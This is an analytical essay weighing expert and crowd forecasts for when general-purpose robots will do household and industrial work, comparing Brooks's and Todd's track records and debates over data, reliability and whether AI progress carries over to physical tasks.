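Brooks sets a strict test for getting around a home, including steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had shown a robot doing this, even in a laboratory, because the "homes" in company videos are film sets with wide walkways and no people. Robots running π0.5 had cleaned unfamiliar kitchens by then, but they had wheeled bases, so they did not pass his test. Brooks goes too far when he says humanoid makers have not demonstrated practical work, since Figure's humanoid did factory work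 for BMW.

Yann LeCun and Ken Goldberg have been less specific about timing. LeCun said at Davos in January 2026 that none of the humanoid companies knew how to make their robots smart enough to be useful. Goldberg's "100,000-year data gap" describes a shortage of robot training data and doesn't predict a date.

### Forecasts from groups

Denain and Rivière released a set of robot questions with Metaculus in April 2026, and the answers suggest that forecasters expect heavy investment. Thirty-one forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80 per cent chance that before 2031 some organisation or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing.

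Groups this small can produce implausible numbers. In October 2025, 23 forecasters answering Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected sales of 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. If shipments grow steadily from about 54,000 in 2026 to the 750,000 that IDC forecasts for 2030, shipments for all uses will total only about 1.5 million over those five years. Some company leaders expect far more. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who predicted robots in 10 per cent of US households by 2030, which would require about 13 million robots.

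A change in a group's estimate can be more informative than the estimate itself. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 42 to 45 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026 the figure had risen to 74 per cent. Cheaper hardware explains part of the rise, since many robots already cost less than $20,000.

By contrast, a forecast about manual skill moved later. In December 2024, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* was September 2026, 21 months away. Ten months later, the median was March 2027, still 17 months away. If progress had matched expectations, the wait would have shrunk to 11 months.

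### Two track records

Brooks had predicted that two kinds of robot would arrive "no earlier than 2028": one that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and one that carries a parcel from a vehicle into a house. In mid-2026 he judged that both predictions would hold, having seen no convincing demonstration of either robot. He now thinks his date for elder care was far too optimistic, because he had expected funders to pay for the basic research.

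Brooks's record counts against people who expected these robots sooner, but it is weaker evidence of his own accuracy. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes early, so a forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside everything would have a perfect score today. Brooks also decides for himself whether a predicted event has happened. He still lists a driverless taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points as arriving in 2032 or later. Many passengers would say that Waymo already runs one, but Brooks objects that its cars depend on remote staff and on gig workers for tasks such as closing doors.

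Software forecasts have mostly erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including some from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

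| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 per cent success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
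| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI checked a survey of predictions for 2025 and found that the median prediction was close to the actual score on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, the median prediction was 40 per cent and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. The main exception was a cybersecurity test, on which AI scored 20 percentage points higher than expected.

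Todd's results are a better guide to what AI will be able to work out than to when machines will do physical jobs. Forecasters were wrong about mathematics, coding and revenue, but most correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd blames some of the errors on doubts that the faster progress since 2024 would last. People forecasting robotics cannot correct for this in the same way, because robotics has no agreed trend to follow.

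People have underestimated how many robots companies would fund and build, but have often overestimated what those robots would do. Omdia's 2024 shipment forecast was far too low. Investment in humanoids rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025, faster than sceptics expected. State of AI concluded that its own sceptical forecast had been right about the product but wrong about investment.

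Brooks's record deserves more weight for reliable, unsupervised work, because it concerns machines that have to work outside a laboratory. Todd's deserves more weight for planning, recognising objects and understanding instructions, which general models already do for robots. As a rough compromise, a forecaster could apply Todd's finding about company leaders to Levine's five years, which gives a range of five to 15 years, or 2030 to 2040. That finding is about software, so applying it to robots is a big stretch, but the range includes Hurst's date and most of the 2029 to 2038 range that Metaculus gives for a reliable household robot.

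### Faster intelligence, slower economies

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Levine, has since shortened his timeline. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

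Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, Erdil put the median date for full automation at 2040 and gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two positions are closer than their dates suggest, because AI could match every expert years before machines take over all the work.

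In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating its own research. Unlike Patel, they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A company may have to redesign a warehouse, retrain staff and settle who is liable for accidents before a capable robot saves it any money. If they are right, even a correct date for the arrival of capable robots would be too early for large economic effects.

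### Does general intelligence carry over to physical work?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars, debate when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and robots could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

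Much of the gap between forecasts comes from disagreement over whether robots are limited by their intelligence or their hardware. Cotra thinks the limit is mainly intelligence. Damon Binder similarly argues that AGI would bring robotics with it. Levine thinks language models give robots common sense that older machines lacked. For example, a language model can work out what might happen to someone walking past a slippery-floor sign, which a self-driving car in 2009 could not have done.

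Lee accepts that AI may be capable enough to run robots within ten years, but doubts that the robots' hands, balance, batteries and durability will be ready by then. LeCun questions the AI itself, arguing that methods that succeeded with language do not work for robotics.

Tests of whether skills transfer to new tasks can mislead forecasters on both sides. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, apparently without having trained on the task. The company later found small amounts of relevant training data that might explain the result, according to *Media Monitor*. Epoch AI notes that developers still need task-specific data for the best results on harder tasks. However, GPT-6 Astra's overall success in simulation suggests that skills can transfer.

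Cotra and Lee also disagree about skills that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if every semiconductor worker vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such jobs because automating them is profitable, and that a more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

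If Cotra and Binder are right, forecasts for capable robots should shift with forecasts for AI. Patel's 2030 forecast for expert-level AI would then imply capable robots in the early 2030s, after a few years of physical trials. If LeCun is right, the breakthroughs in mathematics should hardly change robot forecasts, because somebody still has to find a method that works for robots.

### How fast can robots gather useful data?

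Levine and Goldberg expect robots to collect much of the missing training data as they work. Brooks thinks developers are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing from it, and Hurst rejects as fundamentally flawed the idea that more training data is the answer. In their view, deploying more robots would not by itself bring general-purpose robots closer.

Even for optimists, the forecast date depends on which settings adopt robots first. In The Peterman Post, Levine weighs structured workplaces, which can use robots sooner, against homes, which offer more varied data.

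Suppose, for example, that a fleet starts collecting data in warehouses in 2027, and a fleet of the same size starts in homes in 2030 and collects four times as much useful data per year. By year t, the warehouse fleet has collected t − 2027 units of data and the home fleet has collected 4(t − 2030). The home fleet catches up in 2031, a year after it starts. If homes were not ready until 2036, it would catch up in 2039.

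If training a general-purpose robot takes a billion hours of recordings, a robot fleet that starts small in 2027 and doubles every year would not produce them until the mid-2030s. The robot could come earlier if human video replaces most of that data, or much later if the recordings lack something essential, such as touch.

### How reliable does a robot have to be?

Many manual jobs tolerate mistakes better than driving does, and Levine adds that a robot that folds a shirt badly can try again and learn from the error. He expects robots to start out working alongside people, who can correct them in ordinary language. While developing π0.5, Physical Intelligence found that spoken instructions, such as telling the robot to put the cup in the sink, helped the model improve.

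Whether remote help is affordable depends on how often robots need it. If each robot needs three minutes of help once an hour, one remote worker could look after at most 20 robots. If each needs that help every ten minutes, the limit is three, and the robots save much less labour. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless taxis make a profit, and the same should apply to robots that rely on remote helpers.

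Lee thinks breakdowns matter as much as mistakes. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying, however well it works until then. Six years before the debate, he expected delivery robots from the company Starship to be everywhere soon, because they already worked well. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still far from everywhere, and Lee suspects that upkeep and thin profit margins are the reason. He expects many businesses to prefer cheap specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job, with a person doing the rest.

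Robots could do a lot of warehouse and factory work before 2030 if buyers accept ones that need human help. If buyers insist on robots that work alone in ordinary homes, the history of self-driving cars suggests a wait until the second half of the 2030s, though better AI could shorten it. Widespread use would take longer still. Lee thinks going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired humanoids would take 10 to 20 years. Denain and Rivière's production estimates fit the lower end of that range better than the upper end.

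### How far do experiments limit science?

Amodei and Lila Sciences' Andrew Beam think the pace of discovery depends mostly on intelligence, while Zitnik and many biologists think it is limited mostly by slow tests and scarce data. Kapoor and colleagues support part of the second view, since they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The researchers who didn't expect a major mathematical result until 2054 were wrong, which is a reason not to assume that a purely intellectual step will take decades. Their mistake is much weaker evidence about how long a drug trial will take, because patients need time to get better or worse.

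Confirmed discoveries could rise rapidly in the early 2030s if intelligence is the main limit and Patel's 2030 date is right. If experiments are the main limit, most medicines that begin development now would still arrive in the mid-2030s or later.

The answer could also change forecasts for physical work. Cotra describes a route to self-sufficient AI without humanoids, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory work and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this route might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop, and Forethought puts nanotechnology last in its sequence, after robot factories. The route could overtake ordinary robots only if AI needed very few rounds of experiments to make these machines work.
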